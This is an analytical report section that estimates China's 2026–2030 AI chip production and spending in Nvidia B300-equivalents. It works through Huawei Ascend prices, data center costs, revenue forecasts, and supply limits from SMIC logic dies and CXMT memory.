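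The Institute for Progress later calculated that Nvidia's older H200 beats the 910C by only about 16% in arithmetic per dollar and 32% in memory bandwidth per dollar. It also found that an H200 provides 70% as much FP8 performance per dollar as a B300. Together, the two arithmetic figures imply that the B300 provides about 1.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 910C. This ratio is lower than 2.5 because TPP includes the B300's FP4 speed, while the institute's comparison of the H200 and B300 uses FP8.

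All of these ratios imply a price of about $26,000 for a 910C. Reuters' figure for the start of 2026 is about half that, $13,400. At that price, a 910C would provide roughly 70% more arithmetic per dollar than the H200, reversing the institute's result. It is unclear whether the price fell, the earlier figure was too high, or the two figures describe different products. Reuters gives the price of a "board" but doesn't specify what it includes.

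In mid-2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that the older Ascend 910B matched the H100 on price-performance, at about 22 billion FP16 operations per second per dollar. The 910B had a little over a third of the H100's speed and cost about $16,000, compared with $44,000 for the H100. That parity depends on using the H100's original retail price. The H200 is equally fast at arithmetic, and the Institute for Progress's ratios imply that it cost about $30,000. At that price, Nvidia's chip would have provided about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar as the 910B.

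Blablová and Rahman also estimate that the following generation delivers 64 billion operations per second per dollar for the B200 and 29 billion for the 910C, which gives an r of 2.2. Part of the change comes from how quickly Nvidia's chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that their FP16 speed doubles about every 1.4 years and their release prices double about every five years, which implies that performance per dollar doubles roughly every two years. An r calculated against Blackwell will therefore be too low for a comparison with Rubin, unless Nvidia raises its prices as fast as its speeds.

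### Price and production cost

A chip's purchase price includes the seller's profit. A company buying chips has to pay that profit, but a government that owns or finances the producers could in principle pay only the production cost. In that case, an r based on prices understates how many chips the government could get for its money.

Huawei does not publish a margin for its Ascend chips, so the closest available evidence comes from Moore Threads, a smaller Chinese chip designer. Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) reports gross profit of 989 million yuan on revenue of 1,736 million for the first half of 2026. That is a gross margin of 57%, down from about 69% a year earlier. Gross profit does not subtract research and development costs, and the company still made a small net loss.

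If Huawei had the same 57% margin on a 950DT sold for $37,300, the chip would cost about $16,000 to produce. A state paying only production cost could then get 2.3 chips for the price of one. In FP4, r would fall from 6.3 to 2.7, with B300s still at their market price of $40,000.

Nvidia's price also includes a large profit. If its margin were 70%, a B300 would cost $12,000 to make, and comparing the two chips' production costs would give an r of 9. That ratio measures how efficiently each industry turns resources into computing power. The r of 2.7 is more relevant to a Chinese government that pays production cost while American companies pay Nvidia's full price.

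Huawei's margin could easily be lower than Moore Threads', because poor yields raise the cost of each working chip. A foundry pays to process a whole wafer no matter how many of its dies work, so halving the yield doubles the cost of each working die. Blablová and Rahman argue that low yields make Chinese AI chips much less economically viable and that producers need state support to bear the cost.

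That support can enter the supply chain at several points. If the state helps SMIC sell wafers below cost, Huawei will report a higher margin than the supply chain as a whole earns. If CXMT charges Huawei a high price for memory, the extra money stays in China, and the state could recover some of it. Money paid to smugglers for foreign HBM is a real cost, however Chinese firms and the state divide costs among themselves.

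None of the published estimates gives a subsidy per chip. The Institute for Progress assumed that Beijing might spend up to $15 billion helping companies buy H200s. The same sum would be $10,000 per chip if spread over the 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. That subsidy would reduce a 950DT's price to about $27,000 and r in FP4 to 4.6. Taxpayers would cover the difference, so the chip would cost the country as much as before. If memory limits production, paying more for each chip does not by itself produce more of them.

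### From chips to data centers

Chips need servers, networks, buildings and electricity, and some of these costs rise with the number of chips. This puts a country at a disadvantage if it needs several chips to replace one B300.

The parts of a server other than its AI chips cost about the same whichever chips it uses, so they make up a larger share of the server's cost when the chips are cheap. Adamson and colleagues found that a server with eight H200s cost about ten times as much as one H200. For the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China and sold for $10,000 to $13,000, an eight-chip server cost 13 times as much as one chip. A 950PR costs about as much as an H20. Applying the H20's multiple to the 950PR and the H200's multiple to a $40,000 B300 raises the 950PR's r in FP4 from 2.0 to about 2.6.

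Networking adds to the difference. Using Epoch AI's data on large training clusters, Adamson and colleagues divided the cost of a B300 cluster into 71% for servers, 19% for networking between them and 10% for energy. They then estimated the cost of matching it with B30As:

- Servers would cost 1.1 times as much.
- Networking would cost twice as much, because the cluster would need twice as many chips.
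- Energy would cost 0.8 times as much.

The weighted total is 1.24, so the cluster would cost about a quarter more even though the B30A is slightly better value as a chip. The same method raises the 910C's r from about 1.3 in FP16 to roughly 1.8 for a whole cluster, assuming that networking costs as much per chip as it does for Nvidia and that the 910C needs 2.5 times as much energy for the same work.

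ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* priced entire data centers. It assumed a 400-megawatt site running for three years, with about 312 megawatts left for AI systems after cooling, storage and other needs. Construction costs $10 million per megawatt in the United States and $6 million in China. Electricity costs 9 cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States and 6 cents in China. A 72-chip GB200 rack costs $2.6 million, and a CloudMatrix 384 costs $8 million. Because each CloudMatrix uses much more power, the site can run only 520 of them, compared with 2,154 GB200 racks.

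The totals and the last row below follow from ChinaTalk's figures.

| | US, GB200 | China, CloudMatrix 384 | China, H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| AI hardware | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | $0.35 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Staff | $0.18 billion | $0.03 billion | $0.03 billion |
| Total | $10.4 billion | $6.9 billion | $16.6 billion |
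| Usable PFLOPS | 248,000 | 128,000 | 227,000 |
| Usable PFLOPS per $1 million | 23.9 | 18.4 | 13.7 |

The American site gets about 1.3 times as much computing power per dollar as the CloudMatrix site. On hardware alone the ratio is 1.4, so cheaper construction offsets a little of China's disadvantage. Electricity makes little difference, since the ratio would still be above 1.2 if it were free in China.

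H200s would bring China close to American computing power in total, but at a much higher cost, so the H200 column does not support ChinaTalk's own conclusion that they would bring China close in computing power per dollar. ChinaTalk prices an H200 at about $56,000 as part of a server and a newer Blackwell chip at about $36,000 as part of a rack. Even at the lowest server price ChinaTalk considers plausible, the American site would get about 35% more computing power per dollar.

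The estimate of usable performance also favors Huawei. ChinaTalk multiplied each system's memory bandwidth by 200 operations per byte, which it considers a healthy figure for large training workloads. This puts the CloudMatrix at about 80% of its peak speed and the GB200 rack at about 65% to 70%. Cunningham's model of training on Ascends uses 30%. If both systems ran at their peak speeds, the American advantage on hardware alone would be 1.7 to 1.85 instead of 1.4.

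ChinaTalk warns that its results are extremely sensitive to hardware prices, which companies do not disclose. If a CloudMatrix cost $5 million, the two sites would get about the same computing power per dollar. At $10 million, the American site would get about 1.5 times as much as the Chinese one. The price increases that Reuters reported for the 910C would add more than $1 million to the cost of the chips in each system. If Huawei passed that on to customers, the American site's advantage would rise from 1.3 times to about 1.4 times.

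The totals may be too low for both countries. A reader pointed out that ChinaTalk's American figures imply $26 billion for a one-gigawatt data center, while Jensen Huang usually cites $40 billion to $60 billion. Networking between racks may account for part of the difference. ChinaTalk left it out, assuming it would cost about the same for each kind of hardware.

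## From spending to Blackwell-equivalents

Estimating output in B300-equivalents also requires annual spending on Chinese-made AI chips (S). Figures for Chinese AI spending in 2025 range from $7.5 billion to $81 billion, mostly because they cover different things.

### What counts as spending

S covers only what buyers pay for finished Chinese AI chips, so the closest published figure is the revenue that chip designers earn from them. Huawei pays SMIC and CXMT out of that revenue, so adding their sales to it would count the same money twice.

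Investment in data centers is much larger. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that China's AI investment was about $81 billion in 2025 and will reach $547 billion in 2030, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Capex to Reach USD547 Billion by 2030* (2026). That money also pays for buildings, power equipment, networks and foreign chips. ChinaTalk estimates that a Chinese data center with about 200,000 Ascend 910Cs would cost $6.9 billion over three years. At the early-2026 price of $13,400 each, the chips account for about 40% of that.

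If the same share applied nationally, about $32 billion of the $81 billion was spent on AI chips, and much of that went to Nvidia. Bernstein estimates Chinese production that year at $16 billion, according to Aigazine's *China AI Chip Market*. Using $81 billion for S would overstate Chinese output about fivefold.

Government plans need the same adjustment. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* mentions a draft $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centers with 80% Chinese-made chips. If 40% of the money went to chips, and 80% of that to Chinese chips, Chinese designers would receive about $94 billion over however many years the plan lasts.

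Bernstein also calculates that local government bonds could support nearly $750 billion of data center investment over five years. It assumes the bonds pay for a fifth of each project, so the bonds themselves would raise only about $150 billion.

S should exclude investment in factories, because a new factory adds nothing to output until it opens, and the price of its chips then helps to pay for it. This rules out the more than $47 billion that the Big Fund, the state's main chip fund, has committed to semiconductor development, according to *Huawei's Ascend AI chip ecosystem scales up* (Tom's Hardware). It also rules out spending on chipmaking equipment, a market that Bernstein expects to reach $57 billion in China in 2026, including equipment for ordinary chips.

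It is also hard to predict how much capacity the money will buy. Bernstein expects advanced logic capacity to rise from 30,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 430,000 in 2030, a fourteenfold increase. Goldman Sachs expects the supply of advanced wafers to grow by 46% a year through 2035, according to Caixin Global's *China's Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026). At a steady 46% a year, supply would grow less than sevenfold from 2025 to 2030.

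### What Chinese chipmakers earn

Huawei's AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025, and the company expects about $12 billion in 2026, according to the Financial Times' *Huawei's AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China* (2026). The forecast reflects orders Huawei had received by about the end of April, most of them for the 950PR. The newspaper did not name its sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Arámburo, 2026).

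The 2025 figure looks reasonable when compared with shipments. Tom's Hardware lists 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped that year, which implies an average price of about $9,200.

Futurum's *Escape Velocity* gives a much higher estimate, $4.73 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025 alone. If both figures are right, Huawei earned only $2.8 billion in the other nine months, and its forecast for 2026 is well below the fourth quarter's annualized rate of $19 billion. Futurum may be counting a wider range of products.

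Revenue can also be a poor measure of how many chips a company makes. Huawei sells many Ascends inside complete systems, so if the $12 billion includes other hardware, it corresponds to fewer chips. On the other hand, chips that Huawei keeps for its own cloud service may bring in no chip revenue. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, shipped 265,000 chips in 2025, and some presumably went to Alibaba's own data centers at a price the group set internally.

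Morgan Stanley estimates that Chinese designers' combined sales will be about $21 billion in 2026. Bernstein's figure is $19 billion, but its estimates mostly circulate second-hand. The table combines Aigazine's figures with those that forum user gotodistance relayed in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*.

| Year | Supply from Chinese companies | Demand in China |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $16 billion | $37 billion |
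| 2026 | $19 billion | no figure |
| 2027 | $39 billion | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $91 billion | $88 billion |

The market shares reported with these figures seem inconsistent. The forum post gives Chinese companies 58% of the market in 2025, but $16 billion is 43% of $37 billion. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) gives Nvidia 54% for the same year, which would bring the total above 100%. Tom's Hardware gives Nvidia 40%.

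Most of the figures are consistent if the shares describe actual sales and the $37 billion describes total demand, including unmet demand. If $16 billion was 58% of sales, total sales were about $28 billion, and Nvidia's share could not have exceeded 42%. That fits the 40% figure and rules out 54%. Caixin Global's *U.S. and Chinese Chipmakers Tread Different Paths in AI Gold Rush* (2025) also supports this reading, because it describes an earlier Bernstein estimate of $39.5 billion for 2025 as demand and puts the supply gap at more than $10 billion.

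The same calculation applies to the 2026 shares. TMTPost reports 8% for Nvidia and 12% for AMD, which leaves 80% for Chinese companies. If $19 billion is 80% of sales, the total is about $24 billion, and Huawei's 50% share is about $12 billion. This matches Huawei's own forecast.

Bernstein's supply figures are harder to reconcile with shipment forecasts. The market research firm TrendForce expects Chinese companies to ship over 83% more high-end AI chips in 2026 than in 2025, while Bernstein's supply figure rises by only 19%. If both were right, the average price would fall by about a third, but Reuters found that chipmakers were raising prices. The comparison is loose because TrendForce counts only high-end chips, but $19 billion may well be too low.

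Forecasts for later years differ even more. *China's AI Accelerators*, an April 2026 Morgan Stanley report by Chan, Yu and colleagues, forecasts a Chinese market of $67 billion in 2030, with domestic companies supplying 86%, or about $58 billion. Bernstein expects Chinese companies to be able to supply $91 billion in 2028.

### The formula

Dividing spending by the average price (p) gives the number of chips, and dividing that by the performance ratio (k) gives B300-equivalents:

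B300-equivalents = S ÷ (p × k)

The product p × k is the cost of getting one B300's worth of computing power from Chinese chips. At $20,000 a chip and a k of 6.75, it is $135,000.

Some analysts start from the price-performance disadvantage (r) instead. Multiplying r by the price of a B300 gives p × k again, so an equivalent formula is:

B300-equivalents = S ÷ (r × price of a B300)

The B300's price cancels out here, provided that the analyst used the same price to calculate r. The first two rows below meet that condition and the last two do not:

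| r | B300 price used to calculate r | B300 price used in the conversion | B300-equivalents from $12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.375 | $40,000 | $40,000 | 89,000 |
| 2.55 | $53,000 | $53,000 | 89,000 |
| 3.375 | $40,000 | $53,000 | 67,000 |
| 2.55 | $53,000 | $40,000 | 118,000 |

The two mismatched results differ by about 75%, even though the Chinese chips are the same. An analyst who knows p and k can avoid the problem by leaving out r.

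### Huawei's $12 billion

With Epoch AI's assumed price for the 950DT and the FP4 ratio, Huawei's expected revenue for 2026 converts as follows:

- $12 billion ÷ $20,000 = 600,000 chips
- 600,000 ÷ 6.75 = about 89,000 B300-equivalents

At an average price of $8,000, the same spending buys 1.5 million chips, or about 222,000 B300-equivalents. The lower price comes from dividing Huawei's revenue by Epoch AI's production estimate, so it is not independent evidence about prices.

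An average of $20,000 is almost certainly too high. It implies that Huawei will sell fewer chips in 2026 than the 812,000 it shipped in 2025, even though its revenue is growing by 60%. Huawei is also aiming to make about 750,000 950PRs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). If it meets that target and sells them all that year, the average price is at most $16,000, even if it sells no other chips.

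Pricing each model separately gives a better estimate. Chan and colleagues put the 950PR at about $8,600 and the 910C at $10,000 in April, around the time of Huawei's forecast. The table below combines those prices with the 950PR target and an assumed 400,000 910Cs, in line with Epoch AI's estimate that they make up more than a quarter of production. It assigns the remaining revenue to 950DTs at $20,000 each.

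| Chip | Number | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | $8,600 | $6.4 billion |
| Ascend 910C | 400,000 | $10,000 | $4.0 billion |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | $20,000 | $1.6 billion |
| Total | 1.23 million | $9,800 on average | $12 billion |

At a k of 6.75, 1.23 million chips equal about 180,000 B300s. TPP is a better measure for a mixture that includes 910Cs, and it gives about 190,000 to 210,000 B300s. Using Reuters' higher price of $13,400 for the 910C would leave almost no money for 950DTs, but the total would still be about 1.16 million chips.

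Epoch AI's higher estimate of 1.5 million chips could include about 350,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, which would bring in $7 billion at $20,000 each. Huawei could receive much of that revenue in 2027, because it planned to launch the 950DT only in the fourth quarter.

The price and the revenue forecast need to come from about the same time. September prices average about $18,000 per chip for a mix of 50% 950PRs, 30% 910Cs and 20% 950DTs. Dividing the spring revenue forecast of $12 billion by that average would give a misleadingly low count of about 670,000 chips, because customers who ordered earlier in the year probably paid less.

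Changing k has a smaller effect than changing the price. With Cunningham's ratios of 4.5 to 5.1, the 600,000 chips in the $20,000 case would equal 118,000 to 133,000 B300s instead of 89,000.

### Larger sums

The next table applies the formula to four levels of spending. It uses three costs per B300-equivalent:

- **$54,000:** $8,000 per chip and a k of 6.75.
- **$100,000:** $20,000 per chip and a k of 5, the FP8 ratio.
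- **$135,000:** $20,000 per chip and a k of 6.75.

| Spending | Chips at $8,000 | Chips at $20,000 | B300-equivalents at $54,000 | At $100,000 | At $135,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | 1.5 million | 0.6 million | 222,000 | 120,000 | 89,000 |
| $25 billion | 3.1 million | 1.25 million | 463,000 | 250,000 | 185,000 |
| $50 billion | 6.25 million | 2.5 million | 926,000 | 500,000 | 370,000 |
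| $100 billion | 12.5 million | 5 million | 1.85 million | 1 million | 741,000 |

$25 billion is somewhat more than either bank expects all Chinese designers to earn in 2026. Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2030 is a little over $50 billion, and Bernstein's supply figure for 2028 is just under $100 billion. Spending in those years would buy newer chips, so the table's results are not forecasts for 2028 or 2030.

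At September's quotes, $12 billion spent entirely on 950DTs would buy much less, only 48,000 B300-equivalents at about $250,000 each.

### When factories set the limit

The table assumes that factories can supply whatever buyers can pay for. In practice, the available logic dies, memory and packaging limit how many chips designers can finish in a year. With that supply ceiling (Q), the formula becomes:

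B300-equivalents = the smaller of (S ÷ p) and Q, divided by k

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends can serve as Q for Huawei in 2026. At a k of 6.75, Huawei's output cannot exceed 222,000 B300-equivalents, whatever its customers spend. Spending reaches that limit at $12 billion if chips cost $8,000 each and at $30 billion if they cost $20,000. If customers spent $50 billion, they would pay an average of about $33,000 for the same 1.5 million chips. Huawei accounts for about 80% of domestic production, so the national limit would be around 280,000 B300-equivalents.

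This matters most when an analyst divides forecast spending by today's price. If S is the amount customers actually spent and p is the average price they paid, S ÷ p equals the number of chips they bought, whether or not factories were at their limit. The error comes from raising S while leaving p unchanged.

Such an increase in spending may be coming. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives because of new US restrictions, according to four people cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The article does not give an amount, but Nvidia's sales in China were $17.1 billion in its 2025 fiscal year.

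If buyers added $17.1 billion to Huawei's $12 billion while production stayed at 1.5 million chips, the average price would rise from $8,000 to about $19,400, and output would stay at 222,000 B300-equivalents. An analyst who still assumed $8,000 per chip would calculate 539,000, more than twice the true figure. Production will probably grow in 2027, so the actual error should be smaller.

Huawei's price increases and the admission that Peddie reported are good evidence that supply already limits Huawei's sales. The Financial Times' sources also said that revenue could exceed $12 billion if production grew faster than planned, which would make little sense if Huawei were short of customers. Bernstein considers the supply of domestic chips, rather than money or electricity, the main constraint on China's AI expansion.

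The evidence is less clear for smaller designers. Chan and colleagues found in April that some companies were already cutting prices to win customers, but still expected a shortage of foundry capacity to limit sales at Cambricon and, to a lesser extent, at Iluvatar CoreX, which has access to TSMC. There can therefore be a shortage of Ascends and a surplus of chips that few customers want at the same time.

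Bernstein's *中国AI芯片大报告*, a 2025 report on China's AI chips, suggested that demand could replace supply as the limiting factor by 2027 and push average prices down. Bernstein's later figures, in the forum post, put that shift in 2028. If prices did fall, a given sum would buy more chips than it does today.

Higher prices can raise the ceiling somewhat by leading SMIC to make more AI dies and fewer phone chips, and by letting designers pay more for smuggled memory, but these changes take time. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from the start of wafer processing to a finished package, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. Extra wafers that SMIC starts after April would therefore not become finished Ascends until the following year.

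### Published conversions

TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) examines whether China can meet its data center needs without Nvidia. Despite its title, it appears to calculate total computing power from chip production rather than spending. Its public summary names SMIC's expected wafer capacity and die yield as the main inputs but gives no values for them. The summary also describes a strategy in which foundries such as SMIC double their wafer capacity and designers combine smaller dies in one package.

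ChinaTalk's data center model does start from money, but it covers a single site and includes buildings and electricity.

Chan and colleagues link chip spending to computing power most directly, by dividing each chip's speed by its price. This gives about 0.12 TFLOPS per dollar for the 950PR in FP8. At that rate, $12 billion would buy 1.4 million PFLOPS, or 280,000 to 310,000 B300-equivalents in FP8. But that would take 1.4 million 950PRs, almost twice as many as Huawei planned to make in 2026.

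Their table is less reliable for comparisons with Nvidia. It lists the H200 at 3,958 TFLOPS in FP8, which is the sparse figure, while the 950PR's 1,000 TFLOPS is dense. The H200 therefore appears to offer slightly more computing power per dollar than the 950PR. With dense figures for both chips, the 950PR would offer about 1.8 times as much per dollar as the H200 at the table's prices.

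## How many chips China's factories can make

The supply ceiling, Q, depends on whether logic dies, memory or packaging runs out first:

Q = packaging yield × the smallest of:

- working logic dies ÷ logic dies per chip
- memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip
- the number of packages that assembly lines can process

Suppose a chip needs two dies and four HBM stacks, and Huawei had 3 million working dies and 4 million stacks in a year. The dies would be enough for 1.5 million chips, but the memory would be enough for only 1 million. If 80% of the packages worked, Q would be 800,000, and another million dies from SMIC would not increase it.

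### Logic dies

SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometer and better processes by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called these figures conservative. Bernstein's estimate for 2025 was lower, at 30,000 wafers a month for all of China's advanced logic capacity. Only part of SMIC's capacity goes to Huawei's Ascend chips, because SMIC also makes phone processors and other companies' AI chips on these processes.

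A standard 300-millimeter wafer holds about 80 dies of the size used in the 910C, or about 143 of the smaller dies used in the 950, not counting incomplete dies at the edge.

Analysts disagree most about yield. Adamson and colleagues cite two reports that put the yield of Ascend chips at 5% to 20%, compared with a likely 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell. Before accounting for yield, they estimate that the United States and its partners have 35 to 38 times as much advanced wafer capacity as China, adjusted for transistor density. With a 12.5% yield for China and 60% for the United States, the ratio rises to between 170 and 180.

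SemiAnalysis nevertheless concluded that logic was no longer the main constraint. It expected enough logic capacity in 2026 for more than 5 million 910Cs, or about 10 million working dies, if Huawei could find memory for them. If all 60,000 wafers a month went to Ascend chips, SMIC would need a yield of about 17%, which is within the range that Adamson and colleagues cite. If only 20,000 did, it would need a yield of more than 50%.

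SemiAnalysis says that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month", but it probably meant millions per year. That many wafers hold only about 1.6 million 910C dies, even if every die works.

The low yields apply to large dies, and Huawei has since switched to smaller ones. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, where 70% of phone chips work, about 18% of 910C dies and 35% of 950 dies would work. A wafer would then produce about 14 working 910C dies or 50 working 950 dies, enough for 7 or 25 chips respectively at two dies per chip. Each 950 has two-thirds of a 910C's TPP, but a wafer of 950s would still provide more than twice as much computing power.

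The 5% to 20% range becomes roughly 16% to 38% for the 950's smaller die. The table shows how many 950s SMIC could make dies for in a year, before packaging losses.

| Wafers a month for the 950 | 5% yield | 16% yield | 35% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 210,000 | 690,000 | 1.5 million |
| 10,000 | 430,000 | 1.4 million | 3.0 million |
| 20,000 | 860,000 | 2.7 million | 6.0 million |
| 60,000 | 2.6 million | 8.2 million | 18 million |

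Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million 950-series chips in 2026. At a 16% yield, this would take about 8,000 wafers a month, or 13% of the capacity SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have. Logic production would become the tighter limit only if yields stayed near 5% and SMIC reserved most of its capacity for other products.

### The dies from TSMC

Until recently, Huawei did not depend on SMIC's yields. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. At two dies per chip, that was enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. Adamson and colleagues put the stock at 290,000 B300-equivalents in TPP.

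SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and expected 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Across both years, those chips contain about 2 million dies, not counting dies lost in packaging. SemiAnalysis expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out by about mid-2026.

In October 2025, Adamson and colleagues noted that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC logic and Korean memory. They concluded that China might not yet be making Ascends in volume, since production forecasts were based on models of factory capacity rather than on evidence from Chinese-made chips. The Ascend 950 is indirect evidence that China now does so. According to Converge Digest, a technology news site, the 950 uses a new die design, so Huawei cannot make it from its old stock of TSMC dies. Mass production of the 950PR began in early 2026, and Epoch AI expects the series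 to rely much more on SMIC.

More capacity may come from factories that SemiAnalysis believes Huawei owns and operates. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, and some reports suggest that these factories could produce more than SMIC in 2026. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the lithography market, can also still sell Chinese chipmakers some older machines that are good enough for 7-nanometer chips. Adamson and colleagues want the US and its allies to ban those sales. They note that China has no market share in this kind of machine, so a ban would be hard to work around.

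### Memory

A 910C needs eight 16 GB HBM stacks. The 950DT needs only four, but they are larger, at 24 GB each in the 96 GB version and 36 GB each in the full version.

Samsung supplied most of the foreign stockpile, an estimated 11.4 million of the roughly 13 million stacks that reached China, according to SemiAnalysis. It shipped 7 million of them in December 2024, after the memory controls were announced but before they took effect. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

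CXMT is large enough in principle to replace that supply. SemiAnalysis put its capacity at about 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025 and calculated that less than half could produce tens of millions of HBM stacks. But CXMT had not yet installed the equipment to convert its ordinary memory lines to HBM, which requires making vertical metal connections through the silicon, then thinning and stacking the dies. SemiAnalysis therefore expected CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

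Adamson and colleagues used a similar forecast of 2.2 million stacks for their own estimate of what Chinese-made memory could support in 2026:

- 2.2 million stacks ÷ 8 per chip = 275,000 910Cs
- 275,000 ÷ 5 = 55,000 B300-equivalents in TPP

The same forecast gave CXMT only 40,000 stacks in 2025, enough for just 5,000 910Cs.

The number of chips that 2.2 million CXMT memory stacks could supply depends on which chip Huawei builds. Adamson and colleagues assume elsewhere that each CXMT stack holds 24 GB, so eight of them would give a 910C 192 GB instead of its actual 128 GB. A 950DT can use four such stacks, so 2.2 million would be enough for 550,000 of those chips.

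| Use of 2.2 million stacks | Chips | B300-equivalents in TPP | B300-equivalents in memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, eight stacks each | 275,000 | 55,000 | 110,000 |
| 950DT, four stacks each | 550,000 | 73,000 | 275,000 |

None of these figures allows for packaging losses. If one package in five failed, they would all be 20% lower.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei could not make 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI estimated 1.5 million by adding up four sources of memory and matching each to the chip that can use it. The split in the last column comes from Epoch AI's conversion method.

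| Chip | Memory | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | not HBM, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT (96 GB) | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT (96 GB) | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The 950PR accounts for most of the difference between the two forecasts. SemiAnalysis had considered slower memory as a way around the shortage but thought it unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei announced the 950PR that same month.

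The 750,000 figure is Huawei's reported target. Epoch AI did not derive it from memory supply, and reasons only that CXMT made enough LPDDR by early 2026 to support hundreds of thousands of these chips. Half of the total therefore depends on a target that Huawei could miss, or could exceed if this kind of memory is plentiful.

Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 13 million foreign memory stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. It estimates that Huawei used 7.6 million stacks in late 2024 and 2025, enough for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs at a packaging yield of 80%. The remaining 2.8 million could supply another 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 more because it thinks Huawei saved part of its stockpile by using smuggled memory in 2025.

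The calculation is sensitive to Huawei's share of the stockpile. At 70% instead of 80%, the remaining stacks would support only 150,000 910Cs, and at 90% they would support 410,000.

To estimate how many 950DTs can be made with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT's HBM capacity was 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will be 30,000 in 2026. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, and it expects XMC to make a tenth as much as CXMT.

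Epoch AI treats 30,000 wafers a month as the rate CXMT reaches at the end of 2026, and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. These two adjustments cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what multiplying 30,000 wafers by 12 months would give. Most of the memory CXMT adds in the second half of 2026 will therefore go into chips finished in 2027.

Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips is close to the 250,000 to 300,000 that SemiAnalysis expected, but partly by coincidence. SemiAnalysis assumed about 2 million memory stacks, with eight per chip, while the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate have four each, or just under a million in total.

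The estimate of smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the weakest part of the model, and Epoch AI calls it "highly speculative". Two distributors of Samsung products, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly send HBM to China. Epoch AI treats any revenue above their usual level as coming from smuggling, divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and assigns 80% of the resulting memory to Huawei.

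If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte because of the grey-market markup that Reuters found, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory. By September 2025, the companies' revenue had returned to normal, so SemiAnalysis believed this route had closed, though it thought there could be others.

Without any smuggled memory in either year, Epoch AI's total would fall by 230,000 chips, to about 1.27 million. The chips' combined computing power would fall by a little under a fifth, to about 720,000 H100-equivalents.

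Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is within 2% of the market research firm IDC's count of Huawei's shipments, as reported in *华为“韬定律”新进展* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. For 2026, the article reports only that one Chinese maker may ship more than a million cards. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips, though that forecast may prove wrong.

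DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The 950DT is the scarcest chip, and 160,000 is half of the total in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

An upper limit on national output also has to include chips from designers other than Huawei. By IDC's figures, Huawei accounted for about half of the 1.65 million AI cards that Chinese companies shipped in 2025, while Epoch AI puts its share of domestic computing power at about 80%. Both shares can be right if the other companies' chips are much weaker on average. Dividing Huawei's computing power by 0.8 therefore gives an estimate of the national total, but dividing its chip count by 0.8 would leave out many of the other companies' chips.

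### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI expects China's stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, so it bases its projections only on Chinese-made HBM. The next table shows its results converted to B300-equivalents in FP8.

| Year | Memory available to Huawei | H100-equivalents | B300-equivalents in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | all sources | 880,000 | 350,000–390,000 |
| 2026 | Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 | about 50,000 |
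| 2028 | Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | 400,000–430,000 |
| 2028 | Chinese HBM plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | about 11 million | 4.4–4.8 million |
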